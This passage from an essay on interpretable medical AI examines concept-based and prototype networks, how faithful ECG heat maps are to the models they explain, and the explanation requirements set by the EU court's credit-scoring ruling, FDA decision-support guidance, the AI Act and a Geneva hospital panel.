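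Letting experts choose the concepts can help a doctor notice a wrong diagnosis, but it doesn't stop the network from putting other information into the concept scores. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* uses the features that dermatologists look for in melanoma, such as asymmetry and irregular borders. In one of its examples, the model makes a wrong diagnosis, and a symmetry score that doesn't fit the diagnosis gives the doctor a reason to look again, which the diagnosis alone wouldn't do. But two dermatologists had also selected the concepts in SkinCon, which Furby and colleagues used, and correcting those concepts didn't improve the diagnoses.

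Expert concepts probably reduce leakage most when they nearly determine the answer, as the cards do in Blackjack, because extra information then does little to improve the network's predictions. When the list of concepts is incomplete, designers face a harder choice between accuracy and relying only on the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* points out that some models give the final classifier a second route from the image that bypasses the concepts, and that closing this route can make predictions much less accurate. Accuracy may matter more to a hospital than having predictions depend only on the listed concepts, but the hospital should then not tell doctors that the list explains the diagnosis.

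### Where the transparency ends

At best, only the last step of these networks is transparent, because nobody can follow how an image becomes a concept score or a similarity. ProtoPNet's last step is transparent because a person can add up ten weighted scores for a species. So is the last step of a bottleneck that ends in a short linear formula. But the knee model and the skin model by Furby and colleagues both end in another small neural network, so users could discover a concept's effect only by changing that concept. DisParQ passes its concepts through a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, before classifying the image.

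A transparent last step is still useful if the reader can check what goes into it. The seizure score worked this way, with arithmetic that was easy and boxes that only an EEG reader could tick. A dermatologist who sees no ulcer in a photograph can reject the network's ulcer score without knowing how the network produced it. This check can catch a score for an ulcer that isn't there, but it can't show whether the score for a real ulcer also encodes other information. Yes-or-no concepts and tests for such leakage can reduce that risk, but only a machine-learning expert is likely to know that they are needed.

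A lay user can make the same check for playing cards but not for telangiectasia. With prototypes, anyone can see that two bird heads look alike, but neither an ornithologist nor a machine-learning expert can tell from the picture whether the network matched the heads or the JPEG compression artifacts.

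## ECG models for cardiologists

Cardiologists read ECGs by written criteria, many of them numerical. If an ECG classifier shows them something these criteria apply to, they can check it more strictly than anyone can check why a network matched two bird heads. Older programs measure the tracing and apply the criteria directly. Most newer classifiers are neural networks. Some designers build theirs from parts a doctor can inspect, while others leave the network opaque and add a heat map of the tracing.

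### Rules that a doctor can repeat with a ruler

First-degree atrioventricular (AV) block is a delay in the signal from the heart's upper chambers to the ventricles. Doctors diagnose it from the PR interval, which runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex. *Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026) gives the guideline limit as 200 ms, or five small squares on ECG paper. A program that measures a PR interval of 220 ms reports a block. A cardiologist knows what the delay means, can repeat the measurement, and can see whether the program mistook noise for a P wave. A patient can compare 220 with 200 but usually can't tell where the P wave starts.

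Other criteria are harder to turn into numbers. In right bundle branch block, the signal reaches the right ventricle late. The QRS complex then lasts more than 120 ms and looks like an M in leads V1 and V2, two of the twelve views of the heart in a standard ECG. A programmer has to decide what counts as an M, and a cardiologist may disagree.

*Editable XAI* (2026) describes how researchers turned the nine reading steps in an ECG textbook into nine decision-tree rules. They used these rules as the starting point for neural networks, then trained the networks on patients' ECGs while keeping them close to the rules. A trained network can still depart from the textbook, so a cardiologist who approved the original rules would have to review the trained versions too.

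Programs that read ECGs using written rules make many mistakes. In many hospitals, a program reads the ECG first and a doctor checks the result, according to Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz (2026), in *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*. They cite one study in which automatic readings were wrong for 39% of ECGs, and another that found an accuracy of 73.5% for heart attacks that raise the ST segment. Such rates depend heavily on which ECGs the researchers chose, but even a rule that every cardiologist accepts can evidently fail when a program applies it to a real tracing. Slow drift of the baseline can look like a shifted ST segment, and noise or an irregular rhythm can make a program miss heartbeats. Doctors can often see these problems on the tracing, although their own readings vary with training and fatigue.

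### A heartbeat reduced to 80 numbers

Neural networks can detect patterns that no written rule describes. *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models* (Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues, 2025) measures how much accuracy a network loses when its designers make it readable.

Their design starts by lining up the heartbeats in a recording and taking the median voltage at each moment. This gives one typical beat, 1.2 seconds long, in eight leads. A pair of networks called a variational autoencoder then learns to summarise the beat. The first network, the encoder, compresses it into a short list of numbers called factors, and the second, the decoder, redraws the beat from those factors alone. In simplified form, training minimises:

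$$\text{redrawing error} + \beta \, \lvert KL - C \rvert$$

*KL* measures how much information the factors carry about a particular beat, *C* is the amount the designers currently allow, and β sets how strictly they enforce it. *C* starts at zero and rises gradually, so the encoder has to capture the most important differences between heartbeats first and can add finer ones later. This encourages it to give each kind of difference its own factor. The final version used 80 factors and redrew beats with a typical error of 0.006 millivolts.

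The factors have no names, so the researchers find out what each one does by moving it from −5 to 5, keeping the others at zero, and looking at the beats the decoder draws. If the T wave gets flatter and nothing else changes, a cardiologist can call that factor "flatness of the T wave". The last step is an ordinary linear or logistic regression with one weight per factor, so the cardiologist can see how much a flat T wave added to a patient's predicted risk.

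Patlatzoglou and colleagues also tried a more ambitious last step, SCAN, which can predict a patient's risk from the factors or start from a high risk and draw a typical beat to match. The beats it drew for people likely to die within five years had broad QRS complexes, flat or inverted T waves and no clear P waves, features that cardiologists already know as bad signs.

The researchers trained the autoencoder on about 1.2 million ECGs from a Boston hospital and 2.2 million from Brazil. They then used the Boston patients to compare six ways of predicting age, sex and death within five years.

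| Model | Typical error in age | AUC for sex | AUC for death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network on the full ten seconds | 7.5 years | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Network on the median beat | 7.6 years | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Network on the redrawn beat | 8.3 years | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Network on the 80 factors | 8.4 years | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Weighted sum of the 80 factors | 10.0 years | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| SCAN | 10.8 years | 0.81 | 0.72 |

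The first four models are black boxes. For predicting death, reducing the recording to one beat lowers AUC by 0.03, probably because the rhythm is lost, and redrawing the beat lowers it by another 0.03. Replacing the last network with a weighted sum lowers it by 0.05, the largest drop of any step toward a readable model. Patlatzoglou and colleagues take this as a sign that the factors are still entangled, so the information that matters for the prediction is spread over combinations of them. The additive model for pneumonia had no such loss, but its inputs were already meaningful.

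Some of the lost accuracy may not matter much, because the autoencoder smooths away small, fast details, such as muscle tremor and pacemaker spikes, that a network may have been using as shortcuts. A network trained on the original beats did about 9% worse on redrawn ones, but one trained on redrawn beats did about equally well on both.

A cardiologist can lay the redrawn beat over the patient's own to see what the 80 numbers don't capture, a check that a list of concept scores doesn't allow. But the encoder remains opaque, and 80 factors are a lot to learn. Patlatzoglou and colleagues compared their drawings with the medical literature but did not test whether cardiologists could use them.

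### Named pathways and stored heartbeats

In *TRACE*, Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026) chose names from cardiology before training rather than looking for them afterwards. Their network summarises an ECG in 32 numbers, which it divides into three pathways.

| Pathway | Numbers | Diagnoses it feeds | Usual evidence on the ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfusion (blood supply) | 16 | Heart attack; ST and T-wave changes | Shifted ST segment, inverted T wave, abnormal Q wave |
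| Structure | 8 | Thickened heart muscle | Tall QRS complex |
| Conduction | 8 | Conduction disturbances | Wide QRS complex |

Each diagnosis has its own small classifier, which receives only the numbers from its pathway. The verdict "normal" is the exception and uses all 32 numbers. When the researchers set the perfusion numbers to zero, the AUC for heart attacks fell to 0.50 and the result for conduction disturbances didn't change. The design guarantees both results, because the heart attack classifier has no other input and the conduction classifier never receives the perfusion numbers.

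The pathways reduced accuracy only slightly on two of the three datasets. On the German collection PTB-XL, TRACE had an AUC of 0.920, compared with 0.914 for ECGFounder, a network eight times its size and already trained on over ten million ECGs. On a Chinese dataset with nine diagnoses, ECGFounder did much better, with an AUC of 0.958 compared with 0.893 for TRACE. The comparison also favours TRACE somewhat, because the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of ECGFounder and left the rest unchanged.

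Two of the experiments by Jia and colleagues are evidence against reading the 16 "perfusion" numbers as a measure of blood supply, though a cardiologist might take the label that way. The conduction numbers also predicted ST and T-wave changes, with an AUC of 0.87, so they carry information about blood supply too. And when the researchers shuffled which block of numbers fed which diagnosis and retrained the network, the AUC stayed within 0.0034 of the original, so a heart-attack classifier attached to the "structure" block would apparently do almost as well.

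Jia and colleagues distinguish auditing a model's design from explaining one patient's result, and they claim only that the named pathways help with auditing. Every heart-attack verdict comes from the perfusion pathway, so naming that pathway doesn't help a doctor tell a correct verdict from a false alarm. It is more useful to an engineer who has to find out why heart-attack verdicts keep going wrong, although the fault may lie in the shared part of the network that feeds all three pathways. Jia and colleagues also warn that people might mistake an auditable design for a valid one.

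The researchers hoped to learn more about individual patients by changing parts of the network and redrawing the ECG. Removing the part meant to represent the heart's recovery changed the energy of the ST segment and T wave by 7.7%, but it also changed that of the QRS complex, which reflects the heart's activation, by 7.3%. It is still unclear what these numbers mean for an individual patient.

A network that compares the patient's ECG with stored ones does give information about the individual. In *ProtoECGNet*, Sethi, Chen and colleagues (2025) built one for 71 diagnoses because they wanted explanations that follow the way clinicians reason. They report that clinicians who reviewed the stored examples rated them as representative and clear. This is encouraging, since a cardiologist can judge a typical heartbeat better than most people can judge a woodpecker's wing. But the clinicians did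 not rate the network's matches between these examples and patients' ECGs, which is where the bird networks failed.

### Where the heat maps point

A heat map shades the parts of a tracing that most influenced the network's verdict, according to a post hoc method. For many diagnoses, guidelines specify which part of the heartbeat to examine, so Gumpfer and colleagues could check how much of the shading fell there. They trained a separate network for each of four diagnoses and used 13 methods to explain each network's correct positive verdicts. The table shows the percentage of shading that fell in the guideline region for three of these methods and for random shading. LRP traces a verdict back through the network layer by layer, and integrated gradients adds up the effects of gradually changing a blank input into the real one.

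| Method | AV block (PR interval) | Poor blood supply (ST segment) | Right bundle branch block (QRS) | Left bundle branch block (QRS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shading | 34.0 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 29.0 | 96.2 | 80.6 |
| LRP | 50.4 | 4.6 | 97.0 | 93.9 |
| LRP with SIGN | 71.4 | 63.8 | 87.0 | 75.3 |

Nine of the 13 methods did worse than random shading for at least one diagnosis. Many of them multiply a point's effect by the height of the signal there, or by its distance from a reference value, so they favour tall waves. This works for bundle branch blocks, where doctors look at the tall QRS complex, but fails for the ST segment, which lies close to the baseline. The SIGN correction uses only whether the signal is above or below zero.

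The LRP results for the ST segment, 4.6% and 63.8%, come from the same network and the same ECGs, so they can't both be a fair account of what the network relied on. Gumpfer and colleagues point out that they measured agreement with guidelines, not faithfulness, so the higher figure isn't necessarily the more accurate one. If a network had learned a shortcut, any method that always shades the textbook region would produce a misleading map.

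In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) tested faithfulness more directly. They trained 90 networks on ECGs from a hospital in Utrecht, ten for each of nine diagnoses, and made more than 1.5 million heat maps with 12 methods. The ten networks for a diagnosis differed only in their random starting values and were all accurate, but their maps for the same ECG had an average correlation of only about 0.5.

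The researchers then replaced the 30% of each ECG that a method had marked as most important. If the marks were right, the network should have failed. With a method called SmoothGrad, its AUC fell to about 0.50. With Grad-CAM, one of the most popular methods, it was still 0.92, so its performance hardly depended on what Grad-CAM highlighted. But SmoothGrad was flawed in a different way, because its maps kept some of their original pattern even after the researchers had replaced everything the network had learned with random numbers.

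Slow heart rate, one of the nine diagnoses, shows how much such a network's method can differ from a doctor's. A cardiologist checks whether there are fewer than 60 beats a minute. These networks were given only a single median beat, which doesn't show the rate directly, and still had an average AUC above 0.95. They probably relied on indirect signs, such as a longer QT interval. Shading parts of that beat therefore couldn't show the criterion a cardiologist uses. The networks were also trained on diagnoses from a standard ECG program, except where a physician had corrected them, so they partly learned to imitate that program.

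### How useful doctors found them

Powerful Medical already sells ECG heat maps. Its *ECGxplain™* shades the tracing in blue and scores each lead by removing it and seeing how the prediction changes. The company recommends it to triage nurses, emergency doctors and cardiologists, and also as a learning aid.

In *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification* (Riek, Gokhale and colleagues, 2024), three clinicians reviewed 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain, together with heat maps from a network designed to detect blocked heart arteries. Arends and colleagues report that the maps' average rating was 0.66 on a scale from −3 to +3, which they call marginally helpful. They add that even a well-placed map may disappoint a cardiologist, because shading on the T wave could refer to its height, its shape or the length of the QT interval.

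The best result comes from *Clinically meaningful interpretability of an AI model for ECG classification* (Gliner, Levy and colleagues, 2025). Three electrophysiologists, who specialize in heart rhythm, marked the important features on photographs of ECGs. Their marks correlated with the model's heat maps at 0.94 for premature ventricular contractions (early extra beats) and 0.96 for atrial flutter, which has a saw-tooth pattern. The method can also shade evidence against a diagnosis, such as the P waves that rule out atrial fibrillation.

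These maps might well help a junior doctor find the right part of a tracing. A specialist needs less help with these two conditions, and Gliner and colleagues describe premature contractions as easy to recognise. The experiment didn't test whether the maps improved diagnoses. When the researchers added shadows to the images, the map for right bundle branch block was wrong until they improved the network.

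*ECG-XPLAIM* cites a review of explanation methods in cardiology in which only 11% of the studies involved clinicians and 43% did not assess the quality of the explanations.

### From a bare verdict to an expert's account

Arends and colleagues propose a six-level scale for the information an ECG classifier gives its user. They illustrate the levels with several diagnoses. The examples here all use the same invented patient, a 58-year-old man with chest pain whose ECG shows a heart attack in the lower wall of the heart.

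| Level | What he or his doctor is told |
|---|---|
| 0. No explainability | Heart attack: 97%. |
| 1. Localisation | A heat map shades the ST segment in leads II, III and aVF, which view the heart from below. |
| 2. Feature modulation | If the ST segment in these leads were level with the baseline, the probability would fall to 20%. |
| 3. Named features | The ST segment is raised in leads II, III and aVF. |
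| 4. Causal reasoning | A raised ST segment in these leads, with the opposite change in leads I and aVL, suggests that the lower wall is short of blood. |
| 5. Expert-level explanation | This fits his chest pain and his earlier heart disease. Without treatment, abnormal Q waves will probably develop within hours. |

The man could stop at level 0, because "heart attack: 97%" is enough to make him accept an ambulance. If he wants to know more, levels 1 to 3 won't help him much unless someone explains what an ST segment is. He would get more from the end of level 4, where he learns that part of his heart is short of blood, and from what level 5 adds about acting quickly. A lay reader may therefore be better off skipping the middle of the scale.

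A cardiologist needs an explanation that reaches level 3. A heat map only shows where to look, but a cardiologist can check a statement like "the ST segment is raised in leads II, III and aVF" against the tracing. From there, they can often supply levels 4 and 5 themselves. An emergency doctor who reads few ECGs may need level 4 in writing, because a raised ST segment isn't always a sign of disease, and a lowered one in other leads makes a heart attack more likely.

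Heat maps reach level 1. Arends and colleagues think that prototype networks and methods that redraw the ECG could reach levels 2 and 3. The moving factors of Patlatzoglou and colleagues seem to fit level 2. A program with written rules reaches level 3 without a neural network, since it can report a PR interval of 220 ms. TRACE is hard to place because "perfusion pathway" refers to a part of the network, not a feature of the patient's ECG.

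The scale ranks accounts by how much they contain, so a false account can still rank high. For example, a language model could write a fluent level 5 paragraph about a verdict that another network reached by a shortcut. A cardiologist should probably prefer a level 3 statement that comes directly from the measurement behind the verdict.

### Findings that no doctor can see

Doctors can't tell a patient's sex from an ECG, but the best network in the comparison by Patlatzoglou and colleagues predicted it with an AUC of 0.94. Sex is a convenient test case because the right answer is already known. Other networks are trained to detect a reduced ejection fraction, meaning the left ventricle pumps out too small a share of its blood with each beat.

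Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, hoped that heat maps would show which parts of an ECG a neural network uses. Their network identified the person's sex correctly for 74% of test ECGs, and two physicians studied Grad-CAM heat maps of its most confident predictions. The physicians expected the maps to highlight the same part of every heartbeat, but they usually didn't, and neither physician could find a feature that was consistently highlighted. Both trusted the network less afterwards. An earlier study using the same method had found that the downward slope after the main spike was important, but these maps did not confirm that.

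The two physicians worked in general medicine and diabetes care, so cardiologists might have described the shaded waves better. But cardiologists have no written criterion for sex to compare the waves with, and without one, the guideline test of Gumpfer and colleagues and level 3 of the scale are of little use. SCAN did show some differences, such as taller T waves in men, and these match known average differences between men and women. But its AUC was 0.81, so it evidently missed much of what the opaque network uses.

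A blocked heart artery doesn't always raise the ST segment on an ECG, and doctors often miss blockages that don't. *Machine learning for ECG diagnosis and risk stratification of occlusion myocardial infarction* describes a model, developed and tested on 7,313 patients, that detected blocked arteries better than practising clinicians and commercial ECG programs did. Experts could check the model's reasons by examining the ECG features behind its predictions, and they found plausible links between those features and heart damage.

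Researchers disagree about how much interpretability should matter for findings with no such features. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, a review, calls it particularly important here, because a doctor may hesitate to act on a prediction that could come from an artefact. Patlatzoglou and colleagues suggest instead that explainability may always be a handicap, and that it may be better to demand rigorous testing where accuracy matters most. They also cite a randomised trial in which an AI system that raised alerts from ECGs reduced deaths. Such a trial measures the benefit to patients whether or not anyone knows which features the network used. Insisting on a readable model could also harm patients if it means ranking them by risk with an AUC of 0.76 when 0.87 is available.

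The weakness of this view is that a test covers only the patients and machines in it. Storås and colleagues' network was right for 80% of normal ECGs but only 71% of those from people who had had a heart attack. Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz warn that performance can collapse at a hospital with different ECG machines. A cardiologist with a ruler would soon notice if a program started to misjudge PR intervals, but nobody reading ECGs would notice if a network started to misjudge which patients have a weak heart. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, says that the decision to rely on a model should depend at least as much on clinical plausibility as on performance figures. A doctor can still ask whether an invisible finding fits the patient's symptoms and history, but cannot check it against the tracing.

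How much a cardiologist needs an explanation depends largely on whether another test can check the network's answer. An ultrasound scan shows how well the heart pumps, so a doctor can confirm each alarm before treating anyone, and a hospital can scan some patients without an alarm to find out what the network misses. Tested accuracy, rechecked at each hospital, seems a good enough reason to use the network to choose whom to scan. Today's heat maps would add little.

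No scan can confirm a prediction that someone will die within five years. To check the prediction, the hospital has to wait or rely on old records, which can be misleading, as they were for pneumonia patients with asthma. A model's accuracy alone is therefore a poor reason to give or withhold treatment based on such a prediction.

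## What courts, regulators and a hospital panel require people to understand

Cardiologists can often decide for themselves how much explanation they want from an ECG model, but people who had no part in choosing a classifier depend on rules about what others must tell them. The EU's highest court has ruled on what an ordinary person may learn about an automated decision. US law has a test for software that advises health professionals, and the EU's AI Act sets one for organisations. A hospital in Geneva asked its staff and patients what they would want to know.

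### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified as CK because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK this information.

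The agency went to court, arguing that it had to protect a trade secret and had already told CK enough. It had sent her a score and explained that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her equal weight. In 2019 a federal court found that this explanation did not let her understand how the agency had arrived at the score. But the Vienna city authorities, who had to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had done its duty, although it had told her nothing more. CK sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information she should receive.

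The expert's list included the facts about CK that went into the score, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which everyone gets the same value. Someone comfortable with formulas could recalculate the score from these, so the list comes close to what Lipton calls simulatability. The expert also wanted the scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, to let her check that the agency was telling the truth.

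The Vienna court had good reason to want such a check. The agency told CK that her credit standing was very good, but she had been refused the contract based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The "equal weight" explanation was very simple, but it apparently described a different calculation from the one behind the refusal.

### Why a formula is not enough

The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. It held that CK has a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The release is unofficial, but the judgment supports this stronger reading because it also refers to explaining how the mechanism works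 and what result it gave.

Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court reasoned that the explanation is meant to help people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, and that they can't fully exercise those rights without understanding the reasons for the decision. A company must therefore give an intelligible explanation even if its method is complicated.

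The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. An invented credit score shows how this might work:

$$\text{log-odds of not paying} = -1.2 + 0.9 \times \text{moved this year} + 0.8 \times \text{under 25}$$

The company refuses anyone whose log-odds are above 0, meaning a risk above 50%. A 23-year-old who moved in the spring has log-odds of 0.5 and a risk of 62%, so she gets no contract. Her risk would have been 40% if she had not moved, or 43% if she had been 25 or older. The company could therefore write: "We used your age and whether you moved this year. You would have got the contract if you had not moved, or if you were at least 25."

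She can understand this without knowing what log-odds are, and she can act on it, for example by showing that the company has the wrong moving date or by objecting to the use of her age. The phrase "equal weight" would be roughly true of this formula, whose weights are 0.9 and 0.8, but it wouldn't tell her whether being young had helped or harmed her, or give her even an intuition about the model.

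A company can still use a classifier that only experts can read, but it can't meet its duty by publishing the model and leaving customers to interpret it. Even a short formula may not be enough, since AI practitioners struggled to get probabilities from logistic regressions with two inputs. The Court did not say at what point a formula becomes complex. The two questions for children with pneumonia could presumably be given to a parent without further explanation.

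The ruling applies to the explanation and doesn't require a transparent model. A company with an opaque neural network could change one fact at a time, rerun the network and report the results. Such a post hoc statement can be exactly true of one person's case. A transparent model mainly makes such statements easier to find and check.

If a company thinks that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally ruled out access in such cases, and the Court held that a country may not do this. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025), Austria's data protection authority, wrote to the financial services trade association to point out the ruling.

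### Advice that a health professional can review

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted software that advises health professionals if it meets all four conditions in the statute, which is available on the government archive govinfo. The table compares these conditions with the FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026.

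| Condition in the statute | How the FDA reads it | Software that fails |
|---|---|---|
| It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a test on a sample such as blood, or a pattern or signal from a measuring system | An ECG waveform is a pattern, while a single blood pressure reading generally is not | A program that detects the heart rate from an ECG |
| It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Well-understood and accepted sources must support the information's relevance | A program that predicts heart disease partly from gene variants of no established relevance |
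| It supports or advises a health professional | It offers options and leaves the judgement to the professional | A program that advises patients |
| It enables the professional to review the basis of the advice independently, so as not to rely primarily on it | The professional needs a plain-language account of the inputs, method, data and test results, and enough time to consider them | A program that predicts a heart problem within the next 24 hours |

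The statute doesn't mention time. The FDA infers the time limit from the condition about independent review. Two of its officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), explain in the presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, especially in an emergency, when they have no time to weigh other information. The ban on giving a single answer also comes from the FDA's reading of the statute. Since January 2026, the agency has not intended to enforce that ban where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance isn't binding, so a developer can argue for another way of meeting the statute.

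Only the condition about independent review concerns understanding, and a program can fully meet it and still be a device. A cardiologist with a ruler can check a program that measures the PR interval, but the program analyses an ECG waveform, so it is not exempt. A program that takes its measurements from a written report avoids this problem but can still fail the other conditions. Faruq and Deoras describe software that looks for heart attacks using laboratory results and ST-segment changes from ECG reports. It is still a device because it gives a specific diagnosis and supports an urgent decision.

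The seizure score 2HELPS2B is a harder case. If a neurologist types in what the EEG shows, the software probably doesn't count as analysing a signal, since the FDA treats a professional's written findings on an ECG as medical information. A program that detected the EEG patterns itself would be a device. It is less clear whether the score leaves enough time for review. Seizures can follow within hours, but a doctor can take a few minutes to decide how long to monitor a patient.

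The coloured ECG for patients would not be exempt from device status, because it processes an ECG and because it advises people who aren't health professionals. Device status would bring it under FDA oversight rather than ban it, and the agency doesn't enforce that oversight for some low-risk software. Distinguishing patients from professionals makes some sense, since a patient with 15 minutes of training can read the colours but needs somebody else to check the threshold behind them.

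The exemption has a weakness, which is that the statute requires only that the software be intended to enable a review. The FDA says developers may need usability testing in some cases, but a developer could supply everything on the FDA's list without finding out whether a doctor can use it to spot bad advice. The experiments with apartment prices suggest this risk is real, because people who saw the formula sometimes corrected its errors less than people who didn't.

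The FDA also defines "health professional" broadly, to include nurses, pharmacists, dentists and social workers, few of whom are domain experts for any particular classifier. The agency therefore asks for a description that the intended user can understand. But it accepts a summary of the general approach, such as statistical modelling or machine learning, so an opaque model that uses laboratory results might qualify. Its user could review how well the model had performed on similar patients, but might not learn why it gave its advice about a particular patient.

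### The AI Act and the organisation in between

A bank or hospital that buys a classifier and uses it on customers or patients is a "deployer" under the EU's AI Act. Article 13 requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply clear instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy, its known risks and how people can oversee it.

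An organisation can meet this standard through its staff collectively, even if no one person can explain the whole system. A hospital might have a statistician who understands the validation data and a cardiologist who knows what the inputs mean. But that knowledge may never reach the clinicians treating patients, for instance if the instructions stay with the purchasing department.

Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right in CK's case, this right also covers decisions that a human makes with a system's help. It applies only to uses listed in the Act. The list includes credit scoring but has no general entry for medical diagnosis. The right also applies only where EU law does not already provide one, so CK would probably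 still have to rely on the GDPR.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses on the Act's list, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. It is less clear when Article 86 will apply, because it is in a different chapter. But it covers only systems that count as high-risk, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

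### What a Geneva panel asked for

Geneva University Hospitals consulted the people who would receive the explanations, which the lawmakers and judges who wrote these standards had not done. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) describes six workshops, each lasting about an hour. The panel began with 31 volunteers: 11 health professionals, four software developers, seven communication, administrative and research staff, six patient, caregiver and parent representatives, and three medical students. Four more people joined from the fourth workshop on, and between 20 and 29 people attended each workshop.

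The first workshop used open questions so that participants could raise their own concerns before seeing a framework. All 29 respondents had used AI, but 13 had never come across the idea of AI transparency. In the second workshop, participants sorted 26 possible requirements, taken from the AI Act and two other standards, into essential, useful and accessory. The organisers kept 18.

The panel ranked human review of automated decisions highest, with 84% calling it essential. The figure was 68% each for an account of the factors that determined the result, documentation of the training data, and a statement of the model's confidence. The panel therefore wanted a human check more than an explanation. Patients who can ask for a review need less understanding of the decision themselves, provided that the reviewer understands it better than they do.

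The third workshop presented five uses of AI, in order of how deeply the system intervenes in a patient's care.

| Use | What the AI influences |
|---|---|
| Public chatbot about symptoms and care | What a patient knows |
| Tool that summarises documents for a clinician | What a clinician knows |
| Triage | When a patient gets care |
| Proposed diagnosis | What the problem is |
| Recommended treatment | How to treat it |

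For each use, participants rated the risk from 1 to 5 and the minimum transparency they would accept from 1 to 10. They repeated the ratings in the fourth workshop, after a briefing of at most 20 minutes on what explanation methods and interpretable models can and cannot do. The average minimum transparency rose steadily with the depth of the intervention, from about 6.5 for the chatbot to above 7.7 for treatment. Perceived risk peaked earlier, at triage. The briefing changed the averages by at most 0.25 points.

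Bjelogrlic and colleagues conclude that people's demands depend more on the stakes for the patient than on technical knowledge. The evidence for the effect of the stakes is reasonable but modest. The averages rose at every step, but by little more than one point in total, and answers about a single requirement typically varied by two to four points. A steady trend across five uses is harder to attribute to chance than a single difference, though the panel was small and made up of volunteers.

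The evidence on technical knowledge is weaker. The study compared the panel before and after a twenty-minute briefing, which can't give a patient a software developer's knowledge, and didn't compare the panel's developers with its patients. Some people also joined between the two measurements, so the groups weren't quite the same. Bjelogrlic and colleagues make clear that the result applies only to a briefing of this length and kind. They also write in their discussion that people wanted more transparency as their technical understanding grew, but the changes were too small to support that.

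Participants said what they would want, but nobody tested their understanding. A person might ask for an explanation of the factors that determined a decision and then misread it, as many people did with formulas and trees. The ratings also covered things like data sources and human review, so a designer can't tell from a score of 7.7 out of 10 how simple a classifier has to be. The score does suggest that a hospital should put more effort into explaining a treatment recommendation than a chatbot's answer.

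In the last two workshops, lawyers answered the panel's questions, and the panel then judged 151 concrete proposals. It accepted 79 unchanged and rejected two, including one to record the AI's involvement in a patient's prescription or care plan. The others needed discussion or changes. The panel apparently found it harder to agree on how to inform people than on whether they should be informed.

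### Can a short account stay true?

A simple explanation can leave things out without being false. The letter to the 23-year-old omits the weights and the constant, but everything in it matches what the model computes. It would be false if it described a simpler calculation than the one the model performs, such as a formula with rounder weights. The explanation CK received seems to have gone wrong in this way, because it did not fit the assessment that led to the refusal.

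A true account can still be selective. The company could tell the 23-year-old that she would have got the contract if she had not moved, and leave out her age, which is the part she might challenge in court. It could list every change that would have reversed the decision if the model had two inputs, but with 46, as in the pneumonia model, the list might be too long to count as concise, and someone would have to choose what to include. The Court gives some protection by requiring that people can understand which of their data the company used, so the company would at least have to disclose that it used her age.

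A one-sentence explanation of a decision could expose an error that a patient might miss in a column of weights. The pneumonia model gives an 86-year-old woman with a high fever a 30% risk of dying, or about 26% if she also has asthma. If a hospital let the model decide alone and admitted everyone above 28%, it could truthfully tell the patient with asthma that it would have admitted her if she did not have asthma. She might find this absurd and demand to see a doctor.

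But she might also conclude that asthma protects people from pneumonia, and feel reassured. The sentence accurately describes the model but leaves out the intensive care that explains the pattern. A lay account can accurately describe how the model reached its result, but people who know more have to judge whether the model should reach such results.

The patient also can't tell from the letter whether the explanation is faithful or made up. An outsider with access to the system can run her case again with the one fact changed and see whether the decision changes as the letter claims. Bakumenko and colleagues also recommend checking for stability, meaning that nearly identical patients should get similar explanations. Under the Court's ruling, an authority or a court can obtain the necessary information when a company claims a trade secret, though the Court did not order the agency to give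 CK everything on the expert's list.

A workable arrangement would give the person a short account and let an independent reviewer compare it with the full model. The reviewer would need to know both machine learning and the subject. The Geneva panel's strong support for human review is consistent with this arrangement, but the panel also had doubts about whether hospitals could provide such review. Its support for a right to contact a human was weaker for the uses with the highest stakes, because participants doubted that it was feasible there.

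## Definitions that make the user part of the test

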